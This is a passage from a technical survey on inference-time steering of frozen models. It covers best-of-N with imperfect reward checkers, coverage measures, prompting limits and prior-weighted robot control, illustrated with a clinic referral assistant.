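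A simple case explains the square root. Divide the assistant's drafts into k equally common kinds. The checker scores them all zero, but one kind earns a reward of δ and the rest earn nothing, so the squared error ε² is δ²/k. Because the scores are identical, any method must give at least one kind a probability of 1/k or less, and that may be the valuable kind. A comparator that always produces the valuable kind has a coverage coefficient of k and earns δ, while the method earns at most δ/k. The difference is at least (1 − 1/k)δ, where δ equals √(k · ε²). With a hundred kinds and a reward of 1, the clinic can lose 99 percent of the achievable reward even though the checker's squared error is only 0.01.

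Like the lower bounds for logs, this is a worst-case result, and the clinic's problem may be easier. A checker that scores every response exactly 0.1 too high also has a squared error of 0.01, but it ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-N chooses as well with it as with a perfect checker. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. Poor coverage combined with an imperfect checker rules out a general guarantee, but an operator who knows where the checker errs may still be able to show that a particular system works.

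### Why a larger pool can do harm

Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's drafts are proper referrals, which the checker scores at 0.9. One draft in 100,000 is an empty confirmation, which repeats several times that a nurse has the message but forwards nothing. The checker likes the repetition and gives it 1.0. All other drafts score 0. The checker's squared error is about 0.0001, so it looks excellent on a typical sample. Best-of-N sends the following:

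| Drafts in the pool | Proper referral | Empty confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 299 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | almost never | almost always |

The clinic gets the best results with a few hundred to a few thousand drafts. Beyond that, extra drafts mostly make the checker more likely to choose a draft it has misjudged.

Huang and colleagues prove a general upper bound with the same shape. Once N exceeds a constant times C log(R/ε), the loss of best-of-N is, up to a constant factor, at most

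R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term covers the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers the risk of choosing a response that the checker overrates. Since best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely, the average squared error on the responses it selects can be up to N times ε². Taking the square root gives the second term.

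If C is 100, ε² is one in a million and R is 1, the two terms add up to about 0.13 at 1,000 drafts, 0.09 at 3,000 and 0.32 at 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At the best N, the bound is proportional to the cube root of C · ε², again ignoring logarithms. This is larger than the square root in the lower bound whenever C · ε² is below 1. A more careful proof would not close the gap, because Huang and colleagues also construct problems with good coverage in which best-of-N loses about this much for any choice of N. They add that in practice it may be impossible to know when more samples start to do harm for a given prompt.

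For a pass/fail rule, the prospects are better. Huang and colleagues prove a second bound that uses the largest ratio between the comparator's probabilities and the model's, C_max, instead of the average:

R · exp(−N / C_max) + √(N · ε²).

If the comparator is the assistant restricted to compliant responses, C_max is 1/p and the exponential becomes exp(−Np). This is close to (1 − p)^N, the chance that N drafts all fail. The first term therefore falls quickly once N is a few times 1/p, and the clinic can stop drafting before the second term grows much. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N then matches the lower bound except for a logarithmic factor. The clinic needs a rough estimate of p to choose N, and the best N still grows in proportion to 1/p.

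The two measures can differ greatly when quality comes in degrees. Suppose nearly all of a target's responses are about twice as likely under the target as under the model, but one in a million is 100,000 times as likely. The average ratio is about 2.1, while the largest is 100,000. Missing that rare response would make almost no difference, but the second bound applies only when N is at least the largest ratio, here 100,000.

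### Pessimism at run time

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which controls both how hard the method searches and how far it trusts the checker. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called inference-time pessimism. It uses a second setting, β, with larger values for less trust in the checker, and it works as follows:

1. Draw N drafts from the frozen model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/β over these drafts is exactly 1.
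3. Use w(y) = max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/β as the weight of any draft. The largest possible weight is M = (R − λ)/β.
4. Draw new drafts one at a time and accept each with probability w(y)/M. Send the first one accepted.
5. If N drafts go by without an acceptance, draw one more and send it.

The weights average 1, so multiplying each response's original probability by its weight gives an approximate probability distribution, which steps 3 and 4 sample from. With the exact threshold, this distribution maximizes the expected score minus β(C − 1)/2, where C is the distribution's own coverage coefficient. This objective rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from what the model usually writes.

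In the example with empty confirmations, suppose β is 0.004 and N is large. The threshold is then about 0.5, and the weight is about 100 for a proper referral and about 125 for an empty confirmation. Proper referrals make up 1 percent of drafts and empty confirmations 0.001 percent, so the assistant sends a proper referral about 99.9 percent of the time and an empty confirmation about 0.1 percent. Step 4 takes about 125 drafts on average. Drawing a million drafts to calculate the threshold would not change these percentages, whereas with best-of-N a million drafts made an empty confirmation almost certain.

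The result depends on β. When β is 0.1, the algorithm gives the checker's scores so little weight that only about 10 percent of messages get a proper referral. When β is one in a million, it relies on the scores completely and sends only empty confirmations. Step 5 is also a poor fit for a safety rule, because it sends a draft regardless of its score. A clinic would do better to hand the conversation to a person at that point.

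Huang and colleagues prove that with enough drafts the loss is, up to a constant factor, at most

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Setting β to √(ε²/C) makes all three terms equal, so the loss matches the lower bound up to a constant. The number of drafts must be at least around R√C/ε, which is about 10,000 in the earlier example, where C is 100 and ε² is one in a million. For any fixed β, the bound still holds as N grows. The best β depends on C and ε, which the operator may not know, but the operator can tune β without changing the sampling budget. In the paper's experiments, which used pass/fail rewards, the advantage over best-of-N was often too small to be statistically significant.

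### Simpler alternatives and a different measure of success

To avoid overrated responses more simply, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N drafts and picking one at random from the N/M that score highest. In the clinic example, if M is 100 and the assistant draws 100,000 drafts, the top thousand contain about one empty confirmation, so the assistant sends an empty confirmation about 0.1 percent of the time. Increasing N only makes the estimate of the top 1 percent more exact. The operator still has to choose M, and if M is far below 1/p, most of the top group will not comply.

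Another option is to add random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses this method mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose ratings trained the checker. With a large pool, adding the noise amounts to multiplying each response's original probability by exp(r̂/σ), where σ is the scale of the noise, and then rescaling. With σ at 0.1, about 98.5 percent of the clinic's responses would be proper referrals and 0.3 percent would be empty confirmations.

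Jain and colleagues prove that the best noise level reduces the loss to the order of the lower bound, but their proof assumes the checker's errors follow a bell curve. Huang and colleagues report that, for errors in general, exponential weights of this kind can fall short of the optimal guarantee no matter how one tunes them. The number of drafts the noise method needs also grows exponentially with R/σ, and the best σ depends on the coverage coefficient, which is unknown.

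Sriraman and Block also question whether best-of-N is as inferior as Huang and colleagues' theorems suggest. They judge a method by its win rate, the probability that its response is better than a fresh one from the frozen model, with ties counting half. They measure the checker's error as the rate at which it misjudges such comparisons. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though too large an N still does harm, and Huang and colleagues' algorithm can do much worse. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' theorems concern average reward rather than win rate. For a pass/fail reward, the two are equivalent up to a constant factor.

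When quality comes in degrees, a model can have a high win rate and still rarely produce the response the clinic needs. With a perfect checker and no ties, best-of-16 beats a single draft from the same model 16/17 of the time, or 94 percent, whatever the model. If p, the chance that a draft contains a proper referral, is 0.0001, only 0.16 percent of sets of sixteen drafts contain one. The winning draft may advise the patient to call the clinic, which is better than offering her a Thursday slot but still doesn't connect her with a nurse.

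### Coverage across many prompts

A deployed assistant answers many kinds of messages, and p may differ by orders of magnitude between them. The budget-based measure of Chen and colleagues, which they call the coverage profile, suits this situation. As a formula, it is

Cov_N = Pr( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≥ N ),

where x is a random prompt and y is the target's response to it. For the clinic's target, the ratio is 1/p for each message, so the profile is simply the share of messages for which p is at most 1/N.

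Suppose p is 0.1 for half of the messages, 0.001 for another 30 percent, and one in a million for the remaining 20 percent. The profile is 50 percent at N = 16 and 20 percent at N = 10,000. With 10,000 drafts per message and a perfect checker, the assistant complies on about 80 percent of messages. The average of p or of the coverage coefficient would be misleading on its own. The average p is about 0.05, so sixty drafts might seem enough. The average coverage coefficient is about 200,000, almost entirely because of the last group of messages, so sampling might seem hopeless.

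Chen and colleagues prove that a small coverage profile is enough for best-of-N to succeed when the checker is perfect. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M log(1/δ), the loss is at most Cov_M + δ. Conversely, for any model, target and N, there is a pass/fail task on which best-of-N loses at least half of Cov_2N. In the proof, only badly covered responses earn a reward, meaning those to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of the target's probability. By the ceiling given earlier, drawing N times makes these responses at most N times more likely than under the model, so best-of-N produces them at most half as often as the target does.

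Developers more often judge a language model by its cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. Subtracting the part that no model could avoid leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the target's responses. The coverage profile uses the same ratio but measures how often it exceeds the budget. The KL divergence can change for reasons unrelated to the budget, and it can improve even as the ratio exceeds the budget for more responses.

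To illustrate the second problem, suppose one rule gives the right answer to 90 percent of prompts, the opposite rule gives the right answer to the other 10 percent, and the model can't tell which kind of prompt it has. If the model follows each rule half of the time, the KL divergence is 0.69, and five draws include the right answer for 97 percent of prompts. If it follows the more common rule 90 percent of the time, the KL divergence improves to 0.33, but five draws include the right answer for only 94 percent of prompts. The loss is entirely among the rarer prompts, where success drops from 97 to 41 percent.

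Chen and colleagues observed this in a small transformer that they trained to find paths through graphs. At some points the model had to choose between two nodes, and the correct choice followed one rule in 90 percent of the examples and the opposite rule in the rest. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then worsened as the model came to favor the common rule. The coverage profile predicted the share of problems solved within N draws better than the KL divergence did for large N, and about equally well for small N. An operator who freezes the version of a model with the lower cross-entropy could therefore be choosing the one that is harder to steer.

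The KL divergence can also be too pessimistic. It adds up over the tokens of a response, so it tends to grow with length even when coverage stays the same. If the model gives zero probability to a response that the target produces once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001. That small number is reassuring if every response matters equally, but for a safety rule the one response in a thousand may be the required behavior.

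Chen and colleagues also quantify this concern. Suppose the training data show the right behavior for a task 10 percent of the time, and the model fails to cover a share ε of the data. The bound on its loss for that task can then be as high as 10ε. If the data show the behavior only once in a thousand times, the factor is 1,000, and a model that misses 0.1 percent of its training data has no guarantee for that behavior. Good coverage of the training data is therefore weak evidence of how well the model covers a rule that the data seldom illustrate. The coverage profile usually cannot be measured directly because it depends on the target's unknown probabilities.

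### Checkers that compare pairs

Some checkers take two responses and estimate how likely people are to prefer the first. If the preferences come from one underlying ranking, as Sriraman and Block assume, a score for each response can represent them. Preferences pooled from several groups may not fit any ranking. Suppose nurses rank three drafts A, B, C, an equal number of doctors rank them B, C, A, and an equal number of patients rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

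Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, look instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the example, this means sending each draft a third of the time. Their Best-of-Nash method draws N responses, has the checker compare every pair, and solves a linear program for the best mixture of the N. They measure the loss by the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate exceeds one half, and is therefore zero at the equilibrium.

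Poor coverage increases the loss more here than it does with scores. Let ε² be the average squared error on pairs drawn from the frozen model, and C_uni the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash has a gap of at most 3ε · C_uni, provided that N is at least 4 log(2/ε) · C_uni. They also construct problems in which any method has a gap of at least ε · C_uni/(2√2). The worst-case loss therefore grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, rather than to its square root as with scores. With ε at 0.001 and a coefficient of 100, ε√C is 0.01 and εC is 0.1. The two losses are on different scales, so these figures compare how fast the losses grow, not their exact sizes.

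The proportional growth comes from errors about rare pairs. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely responses, and the checker is wrong only about which of two responses people prefer. A randomly drawn pair consists of those two about twice in 10,000 draws, so even a large mistake about them adds very little to the average error. If the checker instead scores single responses, a mistake about one of the hundred affects one draw in a hundred. The lower bound relies on a rare pair in which the checker narrowly favors the first response, as it does against every other response, but people may in fact narrowly prefer the second. No method can determine from the checker whether they do.

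The second difference is that C_uni depends on every possible response, because any of them might beat the chosen policy. It equals one divided by the probability of the least likely response. For a language model that can write any text, this number is extremely large, so the upper bound is useful only when the set of possible responses is small. Like the bound for scores, the lower bound is for the worst case, and real preferences may be much easier to satisfy.

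A clinic can avoid this difficulty for the referral itself by having its checker pass or fail each draft and using preferences only to choose among the drafts that pass. The frozen model still has to produce those drafts, and Hosseini and colleagues state that fine-tuning remains necessary when the model has a negligible probability of producing good responses.

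## Theory of long tasks and of methods that add to the model's output

A long response can have a negligible probability even when the model takes each of its steps fairly often. Suppose the clinic's doctors replace the simple referral with a twenty-step protocol that includes asking about breathing, checking the patient's medication and finding out which nurse is on call. If the assistant gets each step right with probability 0.1, given that the earlier ones were right, it completes the protocol with probability 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too low for any clinic to find a working response by drawing complete drafts.

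The numbers are very different if the clinic chooses one step at a time. It draws 57 candidates for the first step, keeps a correct one, and continues from it in the same way for each later step. At least one of 57 candidates is correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.9975, so all twenty steps succeed about 95 percent of the time. This takes 1,140 draws of a single step, or about 200 if the clinic moves on as soon as it finds a correct candidate.

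*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference with two coefficients. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a whole response to the frozen model's. The action-level coefficient is the largest such ratio for a single step, given the text before it. For the protocol, the coefficients are 10²⁰ and 10, respectively. In a task of H steps, the sequence-level coefficient can be as large as 2^H even when the action-level coefficient is at most 2.

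### What a step checker has to know

The 95 percent figure depends on a checker that can tell which candidate step leads to a good outcome, which is harder than recognizing a good outcome. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a process verifier as a function that determines whether any continuation of an unfinished text would meet the requirement. In the paper's simplest example, a model writes D random bits and only a string of zeros is acceptable. Generating whole strings until one is acceptable takes 2^D · D calls to the model on average, and a perfect process verifier reduces this to 2D. With twenty bits, the number of calls falls from about 21 million to 40.

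Botta and colleagues also show how hard it can be to build such a verifier, using the knapsack problem, which requires choosing weights from a list so that they add up to an exact total. Anyone can check a finished selection by adding it up, but deciding whether the first five choices still leave a way to reach the total means solving another knapsack problem, and no known method solves all of these efficiently. The clinic's protocol is easier to check because the doctors have written down the steps. A rule that describes only the result, such as that the patient must understand when to call an ambulance, gives a step checker much less information for judging each step.

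A yes-or-no verifier can also be too lenient for ordinary language models. These models give nearly every text a nonzero probability, so a reply that begins by offering a Thursday slot could still end in a proper referral. The verifier would accept this beginning, and the clinic would then have to find a continuation that might appear once in a million drafts.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore use a value function, which for a pass/fail rule gives the probability that the frozen model will finish correctly if it continues on its own. Multiplying each candidate step's probability by this value and rescaling produces correct responses in exactly the same proportions as the frozen model would.

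Developers usually estimate the value function by letting the model finish many partial responses and recording the results. This runs into the original problem. The assistant finishes the protocol with probability 10⁻¹⁹ after a correct first step and never after a wrong one, so in any realistic number of trials it fails in both cases. To get the exponential saving, an operator needs information about the steps beyond what the model's own attempts provide.

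### Errors that build up

Suppose the clinic accepts the first candidate that passes at each step, and the checker passes every right step but also 1 percent of wrong ones. Then about 92 percent of accepted steps are right, but only 18 percent of finished protocols are right at every step. For 95 percent of protocols to be right, the checker could pass only one wrong step in 3,500. That is demanding, but to reach the same 95 percent, a checker of whole drafts could pass only about one wrong draft in 2 × 10²¹.

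Small errors in scores can also add up. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes "a", "b" or "c" at each step with equal probability, and the rule forbids "c". Suppose the checker correctly scores every text containing a "c" as zero, but overrates texts ending in "a" by 10 percent. Choosing step by step then produces an "a" 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 10,000 letters, the typical number of "a"s is nearly five standard deviations too high. The texts still obey the ban, but their distribution barely overlaps with the one the method should produce.

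In another of their examples, the scores lag one step behind, so they carry no information about the step under consideration and steering has no effect. A late score can still show that the previous step was a mistake, which is useful if the system can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB that sometimes erases the latest step, with a probability that depends on the scores and the frozen model. If the scores of finished responses are exact, VGB eventually produces these responses in the right proportions, even when the scores of unfinished responses are inaccurate. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, accuracy does not get worse as responses get longer.

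### Combining parts of different records

A log can contain good examples of every part of a task even if no single record does the whole task correctly. Suppose a delivery robot has to get past two lawns, with a gate between them, without crossing either lawn. In half of the recorded deliveries, it goes around the first lawn but crosses the second, and in the other half it does the reverse. Because every delivery passes through the gate, a learner can join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another.

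*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the concentrability coefficient for whole trajectories with the one for single state-action pairs. For a route that avoids both lawns, the trajectory coefficient is infinite and the state-action coefficient is 2. The state-action coefficient is never larger, and the gap can grow exponentially with the length of the task, because the probability of reaching a state is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that lead there.

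Recombining records is reliable only if the state includes everything that affects what the robot can do next. If going around a lawn drains the battery, a robot that has avoided the first lawn arrives at the gate with less charge than any recorded robot that went on to avoid the second. Once the state includes the charge, the two kinds of record no longer share a state at the gate, and the coefficient is infinite again. If the state omits the charge, the learner will join the records anyway and may choose a route the robot cannot finish.

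For a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so there are no probabilities of different paths to add up, and the two concentrability coefficients are equal at the last token. Choosing steps with a checker can still work because it depends on the probability of each step given the text before it. But to recombine recorded conversations, an operator has to summarize them, for example as "message forwarded, receipt not confirmed," and trust that the summary omits nothing important.

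### Learning from the final result alone

Many logs record only how a task ended. If the final score is the sum of a reward for each step, a learner can look for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals. Jia and colleagues prove that the error of the resulting estimates depends on the state-action coefficient, even though the log scores only whole trajectories. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a pessimistic method whose loss is at most about

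H² · √(C/n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of records and C the state-action coefficient of the best policy. They also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on H and n in general. With twenty steps and C at 2, losing no more than one point out of a possible twenty takes on the order of 320,000 records. Both results assume that the learner's family of reward functions contains the true one.

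Safety protocols often differ in that one missed step makes the whole attempt fail. For these goals, Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need on the order of 2^H records, even when C is a small constant. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two possible actions at each, and the actions in the log were chosen at random. The right sequence appears about once in a million records. All the others are labeled "failed," whether they contain one mistake or twenty. If the label instead gave the number of correct steps, a learner could compare the average scores for the two actions at each step and soon find the better one. A clinic that wants to learn from its log should therefore record which steps the assistant completed, as well as whether the case went well.

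### Methods that multiply the model's probabilities

Many steering methods give each response a new probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · w(y),

where w(y) is a weight of zero or more. In rejection sampling with a yes-or-no checker, w is 1 for responses that pass and 0 for the rest. Methods that reward high scores while penalizing departures from the frozen model often use w = exp(r/β), where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Proxy-tuning also belongs here, because adding b to a token's score before the softmax multiplies the token's odds by e^b.

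No weight can raise the probability of a response that starts at zero. For a rare response, the necessary weight follows from the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are −13.8 for a probability of one in a million and 0 for a probability of one half. Raising a one-in-a-million response to one half therefore takes a bonus of 13.8 over everything else the model might write. The bonus is 6.9 for a response with a probability of one in a thousand and 46 for the twenty-step protocol.

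An operator who knows which token to favor can add 13.8 to its score without drawing extra samples. But if the method has to find good responses by sampling, a bonus of that size corresponds to about a million draws.

A large bonus also magnifies the checker's mistakes. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, study step-by-step weighting with estimated values, where r/β lies between −B and B. They bound the distance between the resulting distribution and the intended one by

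(e^(2B)/2) · √(sum of the squared errors of the values).

The distance is at most 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For the bonus to differ by 13.8 between the worst and the best response, B must be 6.9, which makes the first factor about 500,000. The square root must then be below two in a million. Actual errors may do much less damage than this upper bound allows. But these errors are averaged over the frozen model's own outputs, as is the squared error in Huang and colleagues' bounds, so they barely reflect mistakes about rare behavior.

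### Methods that bring in behavior from elsewhere

If a system uses a second model for half of its responses, it complies at least half as often as the second model does, even if the frozen model never complies. The new behavior comes from the second model's training. Averaging the two models' probabilities at every token is much weaker. If the frozen model gives each token of a twenty-token response probability 0 and the second model gives each one probability 1, an equal mix produces the response with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. ALIGNBEAM mixes only the first few tokens, so it depends on the frozen specialist to continue correctly from an opening it might not have generated.

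Using outputs from outside the model's repertoire also weakens the guarantees about the checker. The best-of-N bound relies on no response becoming more than N times as likely, and there may be no such limit for outputs from elsewhere. A reward model trained on the clinic assistant's replies may misjudge the second model's referrals just because their style is different. Botta and colleagues likewise expect a step checker's accuracy to depend on how unusual the unfinished text is.

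In gradient guidance, the new behavior comes from a cost function or from a model that predicts the results of a movement. If the gradients were exact at every stage of refinement, guidance would only reweight the frozen policy's probabilities. But the system estimates the gradients on half-finished plans and shifts each plan by an amount the operator chooses, so it can produce movements that the policy almost never would. The predictor is then applied to situations missing from its training data. The gradient can also steer plans toward the predictor's mistakes, because guidance favors movements whose cost the predictor underestimates.

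Activation steering alters a model's hidden state using a vector computed from example texts, and the model's later layers turn the altered state into words. Those layers learned to process states that arise from ordinary text. A strong edit can produce a state that no text would produce, and a checker trained on normal outputs has little basis for judging the resulting output. If the checker reads hidden states, the edit changes its input directly.

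A prompt can supply facts that the assistant lacks, such as the phone number of a nurse hired last week. Adding the number to the system prompt can immediately make the assistant likely to give patients the right one, though its ability to use the number comes from training. A reward model that has never been given the number cannot distinguish it from a wrong one, but a rule that compares the assistant's answer with the staff list can. That rule remains reliable when the model's outputs change, as does a check that the forwarded message is in the nurse's inbox.

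### What a prompt can bring out

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies how much a prompt can change beyond supplying facts by analyzing prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors before the input at every layer of a transformer. Soft prompting inserts such vectors only at the first layer, and an ordinary prompt is further limited to vectors that correspond to real tokens. Anything impossible with prefix-tuning is therefore impossible with the other two.

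Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on the others. An attention head gives every position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. If a prefix takes a share α of the attention, the output becomes

α · (prefix vector) + (1 − α) · (old output).

Suppose an attention head gives three words in a patient's message weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix that takes half of the attention reduces them to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, but the first word still gets twice the weight of the second. Fine-tuning can change these proportions, but a prefix can only shrink all the weights together and push the output in a direction that doesn't depend on the message.

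Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. A single-layer model learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but with a prefix its accuracy stayed at 0 percent. Another model learned four tasks without any indication of which one to perform, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix for any one task raised its accuracy on that task to at least 90 percent.

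A larger model with 40 layers, trained on the same four tasks, was then tested on two new ones. The first was to sort the digits and add one to each, which combines two tasks the model had learned. It never did this without a prefix, but with a prefix it was right 93 percent of the time. Sampling a model without a prompt can therefore underestimate what it can do with one. The second task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs. With a prefix, the model was right only 1 percent of the time, even though a two-layer transformer can solve this task exactly.

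The argument about proportions is exact only for the first layer. Later layers receive inputs that the prefix has already altered, so the proportions can change there, although Petrov and colleagues show in a simplified case that attention changes in fewer ways than under fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) argues that prefix-tuning often performs badly because a prefix receives little of the attention when the input is much longer than the prefix, rather than because the proportions are fixed.

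Another limit comes from how a trained model uses evidence. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained to predict tosses of coins whose bias could be anything. The new task involves only two kinds of coin, for example one that lands heads 20 percent of the time and one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. Example tosses narrow the model's estimate of the bias to a single range, and no sequence of tosses can restrict it to just 20 and 80 percent. Soft prompts improved the model's predictions but could not make them optimal. Changing the weights allowed more flexibility.

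### Frozen models that a prompt can fully control

Other theorems appear to support the opposite conclusion, but they rely on specially designed weights. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Petrov and colleagues consider the weights in their proof unlikely to arise from training on real data and leave open what a prefix can achieve with a real pretrained model.

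Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make even a one-layer transformer with random weights approximate any function in a broad class. The prompt contains one vector for each of n sample points, which encodes the point and the function's value there. Attention gives the most weight to the points closest to the input and outputs a weighted average of their values. The prompt is therefore a table of answers that whoever writes it must already know. The table can also get very long. If the inputs vary in ten independent ways, halving the error bound takes 64 times as many vectors, even for fairly smooth functions.

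These guarantees show that a suitable prompt exists, but *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) cautions that they do not imply that anyone can learn it in practice. An operator has one particular model and often can send it only text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove several limits for this case in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. When a prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it.

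They also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average log-probability per token. But even a small change per token can make a long answer much more likely. Raising the probability of a 10,000-token answer from one in a million to one half adds 13.1 to its total log-probability, or only 0.0013 per token. A short safety instruction can therefore still change the outcome if the decision falls in the first few words and the model can continue correctly from there. It helps much less if many later steps are also unlikely, as in the clinic's protocol.

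A prompt that works on test messages may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues bound the gap between a prompt's performance on test messages and on new ones, for all prompts up to a given length at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of up to 100 tokens, they need about 890,000 test messages to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the gap is at most ten percentage points. They need so many because the guarantee must hold even if an operator searches every possible prompt and keeps the one that scores best on the test. If the doctors write the prompt before looking at the test messages, a few hundred messages are enough for the same precision.

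## Experiments in simulated control and with robots

Most of the theorems describe worst cases, so they don't show how well steering works on ordinary tasks. Simulated robots are convenient for testing this because a researcher can freeze a controller, change its goal and run the result thousands of times without breaking anything.

Hossain and colleagues ran 3,900 such simulations with a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah, which is a flat, two-legged runner. For each robot, they took records from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, trained a controller to imitate them, and froze it. They used two datasets for the hopper and one for each of the other robots. The reward has three parts, for moving forward, saving effort and staying upright, and the new goals changed their weights. One goal favored speed, one favored efficiency, and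 one weighted all three parts equally.

### Multiplying a frozen controller by a prior

To steer the frozen controllers, Hossain and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the records, with more weight on those that suit a given goal. They call this network the prior and combine it with the frozen controller as follows:

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)^α · ρ(a | s, g)^(1−α)

Here ρ is the prior, g is the new goal, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the robot follows the frozen controller, and as α approaches 0 it follows the prior. Both networks output bell curves, so their product is also a bell curve. The robot always executes its mean, which is

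(α · m/v + (1−α) · m′/v′) / (α/v + (1−α)/v′),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the frozen controller, and m′ and v′ are those of the prior. The network with the smaller variance, meaning the more confident one, has more influence.

Suppose the frozen controller outputs a torque of 0 and the prior outputs 1. If their standard deviations are equal and α is 0.9, the robot applies 0.1. If α is still 0.9 but the frozen controller's standard deviation is 0.3 and the prior's is 0.05, the robot applies 0.8. A high α does not guarantee that the robot stays close to its original behavior.

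The combined action always lies between the two controllers' proposals, which can make it a bad one. For example, if one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the combined action may lead straight into it.

A common alternative is to choose the policy that agrees best with the prior, subject to a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from the frozen controller. Hossain and colleagues point out that for Gaussian distributions this gives the same action when β = α/(1−α). With α at 0.5, the two methods produced identical results on every dataset and goal.

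### Gains that depend on the setting

Hossain and colleagues ran each method 25 times in each of twelve cases, one for every pairing of four datasets with three goals. They compared the frozen controller with whichever combination did best, and counted a difference only if it exceeded the margin of error of the frozen controller's score. Steering raised the score in four cases, by 55 to 144 points, and made no clear difference in five. It lowered the score in the other three, all with the goal that favored speed, by 291, 878 and 2,030 points.

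This count overstates how well steering works, because it uses the best setting for each case, chosen after the results are known. An operator who changes a goal on a working robot has to choose α beforehand. With α fixed at 0.5, the combination beat the frozen controller in only two of the twelve cases and averaged 1,036 points, compared with the frozen controller's 1,507.

Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing α by limiting the KL divergence from the frozen controller, and they report that this usually comes close to the best setting. Their detailed figures are for the half-cheetah and come from a learned estimate of the reward instead of simulated runs. In the simulated runs, the best combination never differed clearly from the frozen half-cheetah controller, so a poor choice of α might not have mattered much there.

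Staying close to the frozen controller also guarantees little in theory. Hossain and colleagues prove that the change in total reward is at least an expected gain minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, the penalty's coefficient is 19,800, so the theorem allows losses larger than any total reward these robots could receive. They use the theorem only as a qualitative description.

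They also tried a goal that rewards moving backward, the closest the study comes to testing a behavior missing from the records. Steering toward this goal with the prior, alone or in combination, gave slightly worse results than the unsteered controller on three of the four datasets and slightly better results on the fourth. But these scores also come from the learned estimate. If the records show little backward movement, the estimate has little data behind it, so the test may miss a success as well as a failure.

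### Damaged priors

To test the effect of bad guidance, Hossain and colleagues replaced the prior with a random network, added noise to the trained prior's parameters, or stopped its training early. They compared the product with the prior alone and with a simple average of the two controllers' outputs. This average blends two actions into one, unlike the weighted average of probabilities used for language models, which leaves both options possible. The frozen controller alone earned 1,411 points on average.

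| Prior | Prior alone | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |
| Noise added | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Training stopped early | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |

The product outperformed the other two methods with every damaged prior, and Hossain and colleagues consider this resilience their main practical finding. They explain that the formula gives a damaged prior little weight because it is less confident. This explanation fits the random prior well. If a prior's standard deviation is ten times the frozen controller's and α is 0.5, the combined action moves only 1 percent of the way from the controller's action toward the prior's.

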